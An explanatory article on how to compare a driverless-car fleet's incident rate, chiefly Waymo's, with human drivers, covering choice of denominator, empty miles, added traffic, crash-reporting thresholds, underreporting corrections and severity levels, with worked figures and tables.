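# Comparing an AI system's incident rate with a human baseline: miles, hours, road types and drivers

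## What a claim of fewer incidents per mile says

Companies that operate driverless cars usually argue that the cars are safe by comparing their crashes per mile with those of human drivers. Waymo, which runs a driverless ride-hailing service in several American cities, reports that over 271.3 million miles through June 2026, its cars had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. In a September 2026 post, Waymo also described this as "20x fewer" than humans. Operators of other AI systems can make the same kind of claim using hours worked or cases handled instead of miles.

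The 95% figure is calculated from an incident count, an exposure, a human rate and a ratio, so an error in any of them affects the result.

### The parts of the claim

The count is the number of incidents. Waymo's summary reports 55 fewer crashes than expected for human drivers, a reduction of about 95%, which implies that roughly 58 crashes were expected and 3 happened. Waymo includes a crash here if the police report lists anyone involved as killed or incapacitated, whether or not that person was in the Waymo car and regardless of who was at fault. If crashes with any reported injury are counted instead, the reduction over the same miles is 82%.

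Exposure, the denominator of an incident rate, is the amount of activity during which an incident could happen. Road-safety agencies mostly measure it in vehicle-miles travelled (VMT), the total miles driven by all vehicles in a group. A mile counts the same however many people are in the vehicle, even if it is an empty robotaxi on its way to a passenger. Three crashes over 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.011 crashes per million miles, which Waymo rounds to 0.01.

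The human baseline, which many sources call a benchmark, is the incident rate of the people the system is compared with. Waymo's baseline is 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. Because no group of people drove the same 271.3 million miles, Waymo constructed the figure from police crash records and state mileage data for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates. It left out freeways and gave more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. Multiplying the baseline by Waymo's mileage gives the 58 expected crashes.

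The rate ratio is the system's rate divided by the human rate. Here it is about 0.05, meaning the system's rate is 95% lower. The inverse is a little over 19, hence the "20x". In a less extreme case, TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports figures from an independent study of 1.28 crashes per million miles for the cars and 4.06 for people, a ratio of 0.32.

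The 55 crashes avoided are therefore an estimate, and that number depends on the baseline far more than the percentage reduction does. Waymo's human rate for serious crashes is 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco. If the Phoenix rate applied to all the driving, about 27 serious crashes would be expected, and the actual three would be 24 fewer, a reduction of 89%. At the San Francisco rate, about 106 would be expected, and three would be 103 fewer, a reduction of 97%. The number of crashes avoided changes fourfold, but the percentage changes little because three is small compared with either expected number. Claims about injuries prevented, such as Waymo's that at least 841 people avoided injury, are also estimates of a number avoided, so they deserve more caution than the ratio they come from.

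### Who is driving, where, and what else differs

Waymo's figure covers driverless operation, with no human driver in the vehicle. Waymo calls these miles "rider-only", although the car may be empty, and its software can still request information from a remote worker in an unusual situation. With driver assistance, the automation steers and brakes, but a human driver must supervise and stay responsible. A crash rate for driver assistance therefore reflects the person and the machine together, since the person may prevent a crash that the machine was about to cause. It also depends on when the person chooses to switch the system on.

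A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, places, speeds, weather and hours in which it is allowed to work. The system's record within that domain is evidence about driving there. People also drive outside it, so a fair comparison needs a human rate from similar driving. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five metropolitan areas, none of which gets appreciable snow.

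Confounding is a difference in rates that comes from a third factor, such as road type, and not from who or what is driving. Time of day is another such factor. According to *Traffic Safety Facts 2024 Data* (2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, alcohol impairment among drivers in fatal crashes was three times higher at night than by day. A service that ran only in daylight could therefore have a lower incident rate than the all-hours human average while driving no better than people do by day.

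### The national death rate

The human rate most often quoted in the United States is deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles. An estimated 36,640 people died in traffic crashes in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), a rate of 1.10, or one death for every 91 million miles. For the first quarter of 2026, NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) gives 7,770 deaths and a rate of 0.99.

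The drop from 1.10 to 0.99 overstates the improvement. In every year from 2014 to 2025, the first quarter had a lower rate than the year as a whole, so 0.99 should be compared with the rate for the first quarter of 2025, which was 1.05. The drop was also smaller in the first half of 2026, when the rate was 1.02, against 1.05 a year earlier, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026). The rate also depends on who compiles it. For the same six months, *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* (2026), from the National Safety Council (NSC), a safety charity, gives 1.12, about a tenth higher.

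NHTSA counts anyone who dies within 30 days of a crash on a public road, including pedestrians and cyclists. The rate averages over all weather, all hours and every kind of road, from city streets to rural highways, where the risk per mile is higher. It also averages over states with very different rates, such as 0.47 in Minnesota and 1.60 in Mississippi in the first quarter of 2026.

The national death rate also covers every kind of driver and vehicle. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) records 39,254 deaths, of which 30% were in crashes involving a driver or motorcyclist with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 grams per decilitre or more, and 29% were in crashes related to speeding. Motorcyclists, pedestrians, cyclists and others outside a car, truck or bus made up 38% of the dead. The rate also depends on factors that have little to do with driving. Among people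 killed in cars and light trucks, 48% of those whose seat-belt use is known were not wearing one, and more than 60% of all those killed were in a vehicle at least ten years old. A fleet of new cars whose operator requires seat belts would probably have a lower death rate than the nation even with ordinary human drivers.

Waymo's rate of serious crashes isn't directly comparable with the national death rate for 2025, although both are about 1.1 per 100 million miles. Waymo's rate is based on three crashes in 271.3 million miles on city streets, each of which left someone seriously injured or dead. The national rate counts each person killed, not injuries, and covers all roads. The matching figures therefore don't show that Waymo's cars are no safer than human drivers.

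Waymo advises against using a national average as the baseline, because crash rates vary so much from place to place. It also doesn't publish a separate result for deaths, because it says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant one. This is plausible, since at the 2025 national rate about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles, too few to distinguish a moderate improvement from chance.

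### Four meanings of "safer than humans"

People use the phrase "safer than humans" for at least four claims, which ask for more and more evidence.

The most modest claim is that the system has fewer incidents per mile than the average driver in the same places. To support it, an operator needs incident counts and mileage for both the system and human drivers, from the same area and types of road, with incidents defined the same way. The average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Including them is reasonable if the question is how a city's crashes would change if robotaxis replaced a cross-section of its current driving. Waymo sets out to answer that question, and describes its baseline as the "status quo" of driving in the areas it serves.

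A stronger claim is that the system has fewer incidents than human drivers on the same trips. Unlike a county's residents, a ride-hailing fleet drives where and when customers want to travel, and it stops at kerbs to let them in and out. Evidence for this claim would match human and machine trips by route, hour and weather, and the natural human group would be taxi and ride-hailing drivers. Waymo knows of no public data on both crashes and miles for those drivers across a wide range of outcomes. Its local baseline also cannot be broken down by hour, because the mileage data behind it are annual averages. The resulting bias could run in either direction. For example, crash rates are generally higher late at night, so if robotaxis do an unusually large share of their driving then, the baseline is too low and the comparison makes the system look worse than it should.

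Published wording can easily shift from the modest claim to this one. In March 2026 Waymo (2026) compared its cars with human drivers "in the same driving conditions". By June Waymo (2026) referred to drivers "in the same areas over the same period", and county data can support the part about areas. Quartz (2026), retelling the June result from the *Los Angeles Times*, said the humans travelled "identical routes", but nobody had matched routes. Waymo weights its baseline by area, which makes the two sets of roads more similar but does not pair one trip with another.

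Some people mean something stricter still, that the system has fewer incidents than a sober, attentive driver. This is the comparison that matters to a careful person deciding whether to take a robotaxi or drive. Crash records alone are not enough to make it, because the rate also depends on how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover, and no agency records how many miles people drive while paying attention. The national figures allow a rough calculation for alcohol. NHTSA's death rate for 2024 was 1.19 per 100 million miles, and crashes with an alcohol-impaired driver accounted for 0.36 of it. Subtracting those deaths leaves 0.83, but the denominator still includes the miles impaired drivers covered, so the true rate for sober driving would be somewhat higher.

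Excluding the worst behaviour also removes fewer than half of the drivers in fatal crashes. Of the 41,912 drivers of cars and light trucks in such crashes in 2024, 57% were not speeding, unbelted or impaired by alcohol, according to NHTSA. Many of them may have done nothing wrong, since the 57% includes sober drivers hit by drunk ones, but the figure does not show how many were attentive. The alternative to crash records is simulation. Waymo compares how well its system avoids collisions with how well a modelled driver does, one who is unimpaired and has "eyes on the conflict". Such a test can isolate driving skill, which road statistics cannot, but its result depends on how accurate the model of the human is and which situations are chosen.

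The strongest claim is that the system would have fewer incidents anywhere. This needs evidence from outside the present operational domain, or a good argument that performance carries over to new conditions. More miles on the same streets are not enough, because even a billion miles in Phoenix would reveal very little about driving on ice. Waymo has only limited freeway mileage, which it leaves out of the comparison, and its data contain no appreciable snow. It opened its service to everyone in Dallas and Houston in August 2026, but the results it published in September cover five other cities. The company argues that its process for approving each software release should give similar results in new places. That prediction may turn out to be right, and each new city will test it.

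### The order of the checks

A reader can test a claim of this form in six steps. The first is to check the denominator, because hours, trips or people may suit the question better than miles, and the choice can change which side looks safer. The second is to check what counts as an incident, because a company's sensors may record a scrape that no human driver would report to the police. Road type comes third and drivers fourth, because the human rate is an average over particular roads and particular people. The fifth step is to adjust the human baseline to the conditions in which the system works. Sample size comes last, because a confidence interval around the ratio accounts for chance but doesn't correct a mismatch in any of the earlier steps.

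## Choosing the denominator: miles, hours, trips or people

Researchers measure exposure in several units, such as distance travelled, time spent travelling or the number of vehicles passing a point (University of Adelaide, *Identifying and improving exposure measures*, 2008). The right unit depends on the question.

### What each denominator measures

Vehicle-miles suit a comparison of drivers on similar roads, because a rate per vehicle-mile measures how often a vehicle crashes over a given distance. Passenger-miles also count the people aboard, so a bus carrying 40 people for one mile adds 40 passenger-miles, and an empty robotaxi adds none. The British Department for Transport's *Modal comparisons* uses casualties per passenger-kilometre to represent a traveller's risk over that distance, which is what a person choosing between the bus and the car would want to know.

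The rate per hour measures the risk of spending time on the road, and the rate per trip measures the risk of making one journey. If a service takes a longer route at the same risk per mile, its rate per trip rises, while its rates per mile and per hour may not change.

Crashes per registered vehicle are useful to an insurer that charges by the vehicle, but they make a heavily used fleet look dangerous. Suppose a robotaxi drives 60,000 miles a year and a private car drives 12,000. If the robotaxi had a fifth as many crashes per mile, both would have the same number of crashes a year.

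Deaths per head of population measure the burden on a community, which depends on how much people drive as well as how safely. For a young service, a per-capita rate mostly tracks growth. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, calculated from state filings that Waymo's mileage in California grew by an average of 15% a month between August 2023 and December 2025. At that pace, mileage doubles about every five months, and crashes per resident would double with it even if the cars drove as safely as before.

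Agencies have not settled on one denominator. For pedestrians and cyclists alone, the US Federal Highway Administration lists several, including person-miles, person-hours, trips, census population and the number of traffic lanes people cross.

### Walking, cycling and driving in a different order

Travel modes differ so much in speed that the choice of unit can change how they rank by risk. Mindell, Leslie and Wardlaw (2012), in *Exposure-Based, ‘Like-for-Like’ Assessment of Road Safety by Travel Mode*, divided deaths in England in 2007–2009 by the distance people travelled, and converted distance into time using average speeds of 4.2 km/h for walking, 12.2 for cycling and 39 for driving. The first two columns below come from their counts and speeds, for both sexes together. The last column gives British figures for 2000 from a minister's written answer in Hansard (2002), the parliamentary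 record.

| Mode | Deaths per billion km | Deaths per million hours | Deaths per 100 million journeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 3.3 | 0.13 | 4 |
| Cycling | 34 | 0.42 | 12 |
| Walking | 45 | 0.19 | 4 |

Walking has the highest death rate per kilometre, but cycling has the highest per hour. Compared with driving, walking is about 14 times as dangerous per kilometre, one and a half times as dangerous per hour and no more dangerous per journey. The last column covers an earlier period and includes car passengers, so the order within each column is more reliable than the exact ratios across columns.

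The choice of denominator matters even more when comparing flying with driving. According to Hansard, UK airlines had no passenger deaths in 1998, 6 per 100 million passenger journeys in 1999 and 4 in 2000. Cars had 4 per 100 million in each of those years. A flight usually covers many times the distance of a drive, so similar rates per journey imply a far lower rate per mile for flying.

Mindell and colleagues prefer hours for comparing modes of travel. They argue that a car's speed lets people make long journeys that nobody makes on foot, and that people in many countries spend about an hour a day travelling, whatever mode they use. Someone who switches from a car to a bicycle may therefore still travel for an hour a day but cover less distance. The argument is weaker for someone who has to reach a particular workplace, because the distance is fixed and the travel time changes.

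Some comparisons rank two activities the same way per kilometre and per hour, so the reader doesn't have to decide which unit fits the question. Among men aged 17 to 20, driving had 33 deaths per billion kilometres and cycling had 20, and driving was also more dangerous per hour.

### From miles to hours

Speed links the two rates:

deaths per hour = deaths per mile × miles per hour

In an illustrative case, a motorway might have 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles and an average speed of 65 mph, while a city street has 1.0 death per 100 million miles and an average speed of 20 mph. In 100 million hours, motorway traffic covers 6.5 billion miles and has 39 deaths, while street traffic covers 2 billion miles and has 20. The street's death rate is therefore two-thirds higher than the motorway's per mile but about half as high per hour. With the same per-mile rates, the hourly rates would match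 if street traffic averaged 39 mph.

The speed in the formula is total miles divided by total hours, including time at red lights. In 2016 and 2017, American drivers covered 2.6 trillion miles in 70 billion hours each year, an average of 37 mph, according to AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety survey results reported in the trade magazine Automotive Fleet. If that average has not changed, the 2025 national death rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles is about 41 per 100 million hours.

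Hours are often the fairer unit when two groups travel at different speeds because they use different roads or modes. They also suit dangers that build up with time rather than distance. A car waiting in traffic covers no miles but can still be hit, which matters for robotaxis. In *Rise of the machines*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study behind the 68% figure above, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) judged 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars serious enough that a person might have reported them to the police. In 28 of them, the Waymo car was stationary just before the impact. *Risk-Exposure Density and Mileage Bias in Crash Risk for Older Drivers* compares fatal-crash risk per trip, per mile and per minute for older drivers, many of whom cover few miles a year.

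Rates per hour are misleading when one side drives the same trips more slowly. Suppose people drive a route at 20 mph and a robotaxi drives it at 16 mph, and both have 1.0 death per 100 million miles. The trip is equally risky either way, but the robotaxi has 16 deaths per 100 million hours against 20 for people. It looks 20% safer only because its passengers spend longer on the road. Miles or trips are fairer units here. Slower driving may also reduce deaths per mile by making crashes rarer or milder, and that would be a real gain, though trips would take longer.

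A rate per mile can also mislead, because it ignores the choice of route. At the illustrative rates above, there are 6 deaths per 100 million 10-mile trips by motorway and 10 by street. If a robotaxi avoided motorways and had 30% fewer deaths per mile on streets than human drivers, it would have 7 deaths per 100 million of these trips. That is lower than the human rate by street but higher than the human rate by motorway.

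A robotaxi fleet's hourly incident rate also depends on which hours are counted. Abdelhalim found that by the end of 2025, Waymo's cars in California spent about 18 minutes between passenger trips. If the denominator included the time they spent parked between trips, their hourly rate would fall without any change in their driving.

### Where the miles come from

A company can log every mile its fleet drives, and Waymo publishes its mileage to the nearest thousand miles. Nobody logs all the miles that people drive, so agencies estimate them. They can count traffic at points on the road network and scale up, or they can ask people. In Britain's National Travel Survey, members of 15,000 households a year keep a travel diary for a week. Some national statistics come from multiplying the number of vehicles by an estimate of yearly distance per vehicle, according to *Defining a common set of indicators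 to monitor road accidents*.

An error in the mileage estimate causes a similar error in the crash rate. If people really drove 10% more than estimated, their true crash rate is about 9% lower than the published one. As a guide to the size of such errors, Mindell and colleagues report that British estimates of cycling from the travel survey and from traffic counts agreed within 10% over a decade. Both sources leave out paths closed to motor vehicles, so both could be too low. A 10% error in human mileage would move the IIHS rate ratio of 0.32 to somewhere between 0.29 and 0.35, and the reduction from 68% to between 65% and 71%. That matters little for so large a reduction, but the same error could account for all of a reported 8% reduction. Waymo calculates its confidence intervals from crash counts, so they don't include uncertainty about mileage.

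Fleet mileage has a different weakness, which is that no national rule in the United States requires companies to publish it. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a rate only for Waymo because other operators released little or nothing. Waymo's figure covers only driverless miles, so a fair rate must also exclude crashes that happened with a human supervisor in the driver's seat.

Human mileage data also lack detail. Teoh and colleagues used federal estimates by urban area and road type, which let them exclude motorways from the comparison. Like the mileage data behind Waymo's baseline, these were annual figures with no breakdown by hour. They also weren't broken down by vehicle type, weather or the driver's condition. In the IIHS comparison, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's cars may do a larger share of their driving at night,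 or they may perform worse at night, but nobody can tell which without hourly mileage for both sides. The study recommends requiring companies to report mileage by month and place, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately.

### Empty cars

A human-driven car always has at least one person in it. When a driverless car crashes with nobody aboard, there are fewer people to injure.

Waymo's cars drive many of their miles empty. California makes robotaxi companies report their miles with and without passengers, and Abdelhalim found that Waymo's cars had a passenger aboard for about 54% of 86 million miles between August 2023 and December 2025. The share rose from 36% in the first month and levelled off at 55–57% in mid-2025. In the third quarter of 2026, nearly half the miles were still driven without a passenger, according to state data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit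 A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

Human ride-hailing drivers also cover long distances without a passenger. *How Much Ridehail Travel Is Deadheading?* (Young, Allen and Wang, 2026) estimated that such driving made up about a third of drivers' distance and 48% of their time on the apps in Toronto in 2025. But a human-driven car always carries at least one person, the driver. Waymo's trips carried about 1.4 passengers on average, so a Waymo car in California carried an average of roughly 0.75 people over all its miles, including those without passengers.

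Of the 64 crashed Waymo cars in the IIHS study, 31 (48%) were empty. That is close to the empty share of the mileage, which suggests that empty cars crash about as often per mile as occupied ones, although the two figures come from different periods and cities. But the crashes of empty cars caused injuries less often. Teoh and colleagues found that 25 of the 31 (81%) damaged only property, compared with 18 of the 33 (55%) with people aboard.

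Driverless crashes injure people less often than human ones, and Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated how much of that gap occupancy explains. In a sample of more serious crashes from several operators, someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. Among driverless crashes with an occupied car, the share was 44%, which narrows the gap to 21.8 points. Occupancy accounts for about 42% of the gap. Part of this effect may come from the trips themselves, because a car with a paying passenger may take different routes, at different hours and speeds, from a car driving to its next pickup.

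The 42% refers to how often a crash injures someone. It does not mean that 42% of Waymo's reduction in injury crashes per mile is an artefact, since much of that reduction comes from having fewer crashes. As a rough check, 21 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS counts involved an injury or unknown severity, a rate per mile about 75% below the human rate on the same definition. If all 64 cars had been occupied, and injuries had been as frequent as in the 33 that were, there would have been about 29 such crashes, and the rate would have been about 66% below the human rate. The numbers are small, but on this evidence occupancy explains a modest part of the difference per mile.

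Waymo replies that airbags in its cars deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Across its five cities, crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle were 82% below the human baseline, and so were crashes with a reported injury. If empty cars explained most of the benefit, the reduction should be clearly larger for injury crashes than for airbag crashes. It was larger only in San Francisco and smaller in the other four cities. An empty robotaxi can also injure pedestrians and people in other cars, and Waymo's figures include those injuries. This is a good argument against occupancy as the main explanation, but it doesn't measure how much occupancy contributes.

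Whether to correct for empty cars depends on the question. Someone judging how well the software drives should correct for them or compare airbag deployments instead of injuries. Empty seats do reduce a city's injury total, though, because nobody is in them to be hurt. Teoh and colleagues call this effect a statistical bias but accept that it may also benefit the population.

If the question is how many crashes it takes to get people where they are going, the denominator should leave out empty miles, but crashes on those miles still count. Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles become about 1.2 per million miles with a passenger aboard, if the share of miles that carry a passenger is 54% in its other cities, as it is in California. The human baseline of 3.77 barely changes, because the driver of a private car is usually the traveller and nearly all of the miles serve someone's trip.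 The reduction therefore shrinks from 82% to about 67%. Against ride-hailing drivers who crash at the average rate and drive a third of their distance without a passenger, as in Toronto, it would be about 78%. The most direct measure of a passenger's risk would be passengers injured per passenger-mile, but nobody can compute it from federal crash reports, which, as Waymo points out, record only the worst injury in a crash and not how many people were hurt.

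### Added traffic

A lower rate per mile can go with more total harm if people and vehicles travel enough extra miles. Let r be the rate ratio, s the share of existing human miles that the system takes over, and a the miles that the system adds, as a fraction of the original total. If total harm was 1 at the start, it becomes

(1 − s) + r(s + a)

and harm breaks even when

a = s(1 − r) / r

If the system takes over all the driving, s is 1 and break-even comes when total mileage reaches 1/r times the original. An 80% reduction makes r equal to 0.2, so total mileage would have to reach five times the original before harm returned to its old level.

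Waymo gives a different threshold, stating that its cars prevent more than 80% of injury crashes and that total vehicle miles would therefore have to rise by over 80% for crashes to increase. But a cut in the crash rate doesn't convert into growth in miles that way. If Waymo drove all the miles and the total grew by 80%, injury crashes would be 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 of their old level, or 64% lower, so the threshold in that case is well above 80%. When the system takes over only part of the driving, the threshold is lower and can fall far below 80%.

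| Share of human miles the system takes over | Growth in total miles at which harm breaks even |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 200% |
| 100% | 400% |

Waymo's figure is right only for a system that replaces a fifth of human driving. In the areas and years of the IIHS study, Waymo drove about 50 million miles, far less than a fifth of the about 222 billion that people drove. Even if each Waymo mile had replaced a human one, a further increase of less than 0.1% in total miles would have cancelled the benefit.

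The same condition can be stated without the size of the fleet. Harm falls as long as the system drives fewer than 1/r miles for every human mile it removes. With an 80% reduction in the rate, the limit is five miles. In California, Waymo's cars drove about 1.9 miles for each mile with a passenger aboard, so harm would fall by more than 60% if every passenger would otherwise have travelled the same distance by private car. Some passengers would have taken a bus, walked or stayed at home, and their rides remove no car miles. Harm still falls as long as more than about 37% of passenger miles replace car miles.

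Waymo points to studies in which shared driverless cars reduce total traffic. *Self-driving vehicles could widen access while adding traffic* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a 2026 review in the journal *Travel Behaviour and Society* that combined 195 estimates from 26 articles and found an average increase of 5.95% in vehicle miles travelled in American cities. The review covers both shared and private vehicles, and its average summarises research estimates, not measured traffic. If driverless cars did all of that extra driving and caused a fifth as much harm per mile as human drivers, they would need to replace only about 1.5% of existing human miles to keep total harm from rising.

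These results assume that the miles the system removes carry average risk. Removing a mile prevents more harm if robotaxis mostly replace drunk drivers late at night, and less if they mostly replace careful taxi drivers. The formula also assumes that the crash rate of the remaining human drivers stays constant, although heavier traffic could raise or lower it. The rate ratio must also hold on the added miles, which may be on unfamiliar roads. This ratio varies by type of harm, and the 80% figure applies to injury crashes, not deaths. If the reduction in deaths were 50%, the system could drive only two miles for each human mile it removed without increasing deaths, barely more than the 1.9 miles its cars in California drive for each mile with a passenger.

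## Counting the same incidents for machines and people

Companies that operate self-driving cars have to report scrapes that most human drivers would never mention to the police. The two rates of recorded crashes per mile therefore cover different kinds of event, even if both mileages are exact.

### Two sets of reporting rules

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as a physical impact that results, or allegedly results, in any property damage, injury or death. The order applies if the automation was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. Companies must report even unverified allegations, and can face fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

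Under the earlier version of NHTSA's reporting requirements, companies had to report any driverless car crash that caused injury or property damage, according to *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023), a summary by the law firm Buchalter. The amendment in force from 16 June 2025 raised the threshold for property damage to an expected $1,000. Companies must still report crashes with less damage if their car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. They have five days to report a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a tow-away or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist.

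The main change is that companies no longer report light knocks from other vehicles. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the agency wanted to filter out many cases in which another vehicle hit a stationary car. Such cases were common. Of the 577 company-reported crashes from 2021 to 2024 that Teoh and colleagues judged too minor for a person to report, 368 happened while the automated car was stopped. A fleet's reported crashes per mile could therefore have fallen in mid-2025 without any change in its driving.

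For driver assistance, NHTSA's crash-reporting order covers only crashes with a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or a collision with someone outside a car. NHTSA expects about 3,700 reports a year for driver assistance and about 5,400 for automated driving. Comparing these totals doesn't show which technology is safer, because the reporting thresholds differ and the order doesn't collect mileage. Carmakers may also never hear about some crashes of privately owned cars. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) criticised the amendment to the order for doing little about underreporting by companies.

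Counting rows in the federal database overstates the number of crashes, because several companies could report the same crash and each could file updates. Teoh and colleagues found that 1,692 records described only 977 incidents. The amendment removed most of the duplicate reporting, but the older files still contain duplicates.

Human drivers' crashes fall under state reporting rules. For crashes that damage only property, the reporting threshold is $1,000 in California and Texas, $300 in Arizona and $3,000 in Hawaii, according to *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019*, a NHTSA report by Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023). Even when a driver calls the police, officers may not file a report if they think the damage falls below the threshold. Many drivers don't call, partly to avoid higher insurance premiums, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*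 (2026).

The federal order and California now both use a $1,000 damage threshold, but the resulting counts still differ. A robotaxi has expensive exterior sensors, so a light scrape can cost more than $1,000, and its operator must also report some damage below that amount. In a comment to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) wrote that it was unclear whether the amended order produces data comparable to police reports. NHTSA replied that the order is an early-warning system for defects and was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons.

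### Correcting for unreported crashes

Researchers can make the counts comparable by adding crashes that police never recorded to the human count or by removing minor crashes from the machine count. Teoh and colleagues removed minor crashes. They read the companies' crash descriptions and kept the 22% of crashes that they judged a reasonable person would have reported. Waymo instead raises the human count for injury crashes, using a national estimate of how many go unreported.

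Blincoe and colleagues calculated that police reports miss 59.7% of crashes with only property damage and 31.9% of crashes with an injury. Waymo's website gives the property-damage figure as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another, but the table in the Blincoe report supports 60%. If 60% of these crashes go unreported, the true human rate is 2.5 times the reported one, and if 70% do, it is 3.3 times.

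The correction is

true rate = reported rate / (1 − share unreported)

A reported rate of 2.0 injury crashes per million miles therefore becomes 2.0 / 0.68 = 2.9. Waymo's baseline of 3.77 already includes this adjustment. Without it, the calculated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

The estimates rest on old data. In 2009 and 2010, a NHTSA contractor interviewed about 2,300 households that had been in a crash during the previous year. Their answers implied that about 36% of crash-damaged vehicles with no injured occupants went unreported. Insurance records showed many more claims than the survey did, and Blincoe and colleagues trusted the records more, so they raised the property-damage estimate to 60%. For injuries, they kept rates derived largely from the survey, then increased their count of unreported injuries by about half to include other people hurt in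 the same vehicle.

Using 32% today assumes that drivers' habits have not changed since then, that the national share applies in each city, and that unreported human crashes resemble the minor ones that companies report. Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary by place and says a confidence interval for the estimate is hard to compute. The table shows how much a local error would matter if police recorded 2.0 injury crashes per million miles.

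| True share unreported | Corrected human rate | System with 0.5 per million miles | System with 2.2 per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 75% lower | 10% higher |
| 20% | 2.5 | 80% lower | 12% lower |
| 32% | 2.9 | 83% lower | 25% lower |
| 45% | 3.6 | 86% lower | 40% lower |

If the reduction is large, no plausible error in the correction would eliminate it. But whether the second system looks better or worse than people depends on the correction.

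Police data suggest that crash reporting varies between cities. In the figures Teoh and colleagues compiled, human drivers had injury crashes at almost the same rate in Phoenix and San Francisco, 1.33 and 1.27 per million miles. But for crashes of all severities, the rate was 4.63 in Phoenix and 2.40 in San Francisco. Arizona's lower damage threshold may explain some of this difference, and people or police in San Francisco may also report fewer minor crashes.

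Waymo's rate for all police-reportable crashes was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. For injury crashes, the reductions were 81% in Phoenix and 76% in San Francisco, although these figures are based on only about a dozen Waymo crashes. San Francisco's weaker overall result may therefore be due more to human crashes missing from the data than to Waymo's driving there.

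### Crashes and crashed vehicles

Even with perfect reporting, an analyst can mistakenly compare a rate of crashes with a rate of crashed vehicles. American police reported 5,930,496 crashes involving 10,528,849 vehicles in 2022, and people drove about 3.2 trillion miles that year, according to figures Waymo cites. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles.

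A fleet's record should be compared with the human vehicle-level rate, which counts each vehicle in a crash separately. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. They have had one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 per 100 miles, but each of them has crashed once in 100 miles. If a robotaxi drives 100 miles and then collides with a private car, its operator counts one collision in 100 miles because it leaves out the private car's miles. The matching human rate is therefore 1 per 100 miles.

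Official summaries often list crashes rather than crashed vehicles, so it is easy to compare a fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the human crash rate by mistake. A fleet with 2.5 crashed vehicles per million miles is about a quarter below the correct human figure of 3.3 crashed vehicles, but it would look about a third worse than people if compared with the human figure of 1.9 crashes.

As fleets grow, operators could make the opposite mistake and count only one crashed vehicle when two of their own cars collide. They should count two, because the miles of both cars are in the denominator. Cars from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, sideswiped each other in two minor incidents in 2023.

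The national death rate uses a third unit, people killed per mile. A two-car collision that kills one person counts as one death in that rate but as two vehicles in a rate of vehicles involved in fatal crashes. In the cities and years Teoh and colleagues studied, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles, twice the national death rate of 1.10. Some of the gap comes from differences in roads and years, but an operator that compared its cars' involvement in fatal crashes with 1.10 would make its fleet look worse than it is.

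### From any contact to death

Analysts can avoid part of the reporting problem by counting only more serious outcomes. The table lists the usual severity levels, with vehicle-level rates per 100 million miles.

| Outcome | Human cases missing from police records | Human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any contact | Unknown | Unknown | Not comparable |
| Police-reportable crash | 53% of all crashes | 406 | 128 |
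| Any injury | 32% | 377 | 67 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | No estimate | 161 | 29 |
| Serious injury or death | About 6% of serious injuries | 21 | 1 |
| Death | None | 2.2 | No separate result |

The missing shares come from Blincoe and colleagues. The rates for police-reportable crashes and deaths come from Teoh and colleagues. The other rates come from Waymo, whose injury baseline includes the 32% correction. Human and Waymo rates are comparable within each row, but the periods covered and the weighting of areas differ between rows.

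The mildest collisions provide the most data but are the hardest to compare with human driving. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of those Waymo reported to NHTSA changed neither vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mph. Waymo says nobody can estimate a matching human figure with much certainty. Police record nearly all deaths, but deaths are too rare for Waymo to publish a separate result for them.

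Serious injuries are also well recorded, but Waymo's rate is based on only three crashes. That count could rise, because the company marks a case as unknown if the police report hasn't arrived by publication. Two more crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to about 91%, which wouldn't change the conclusion.

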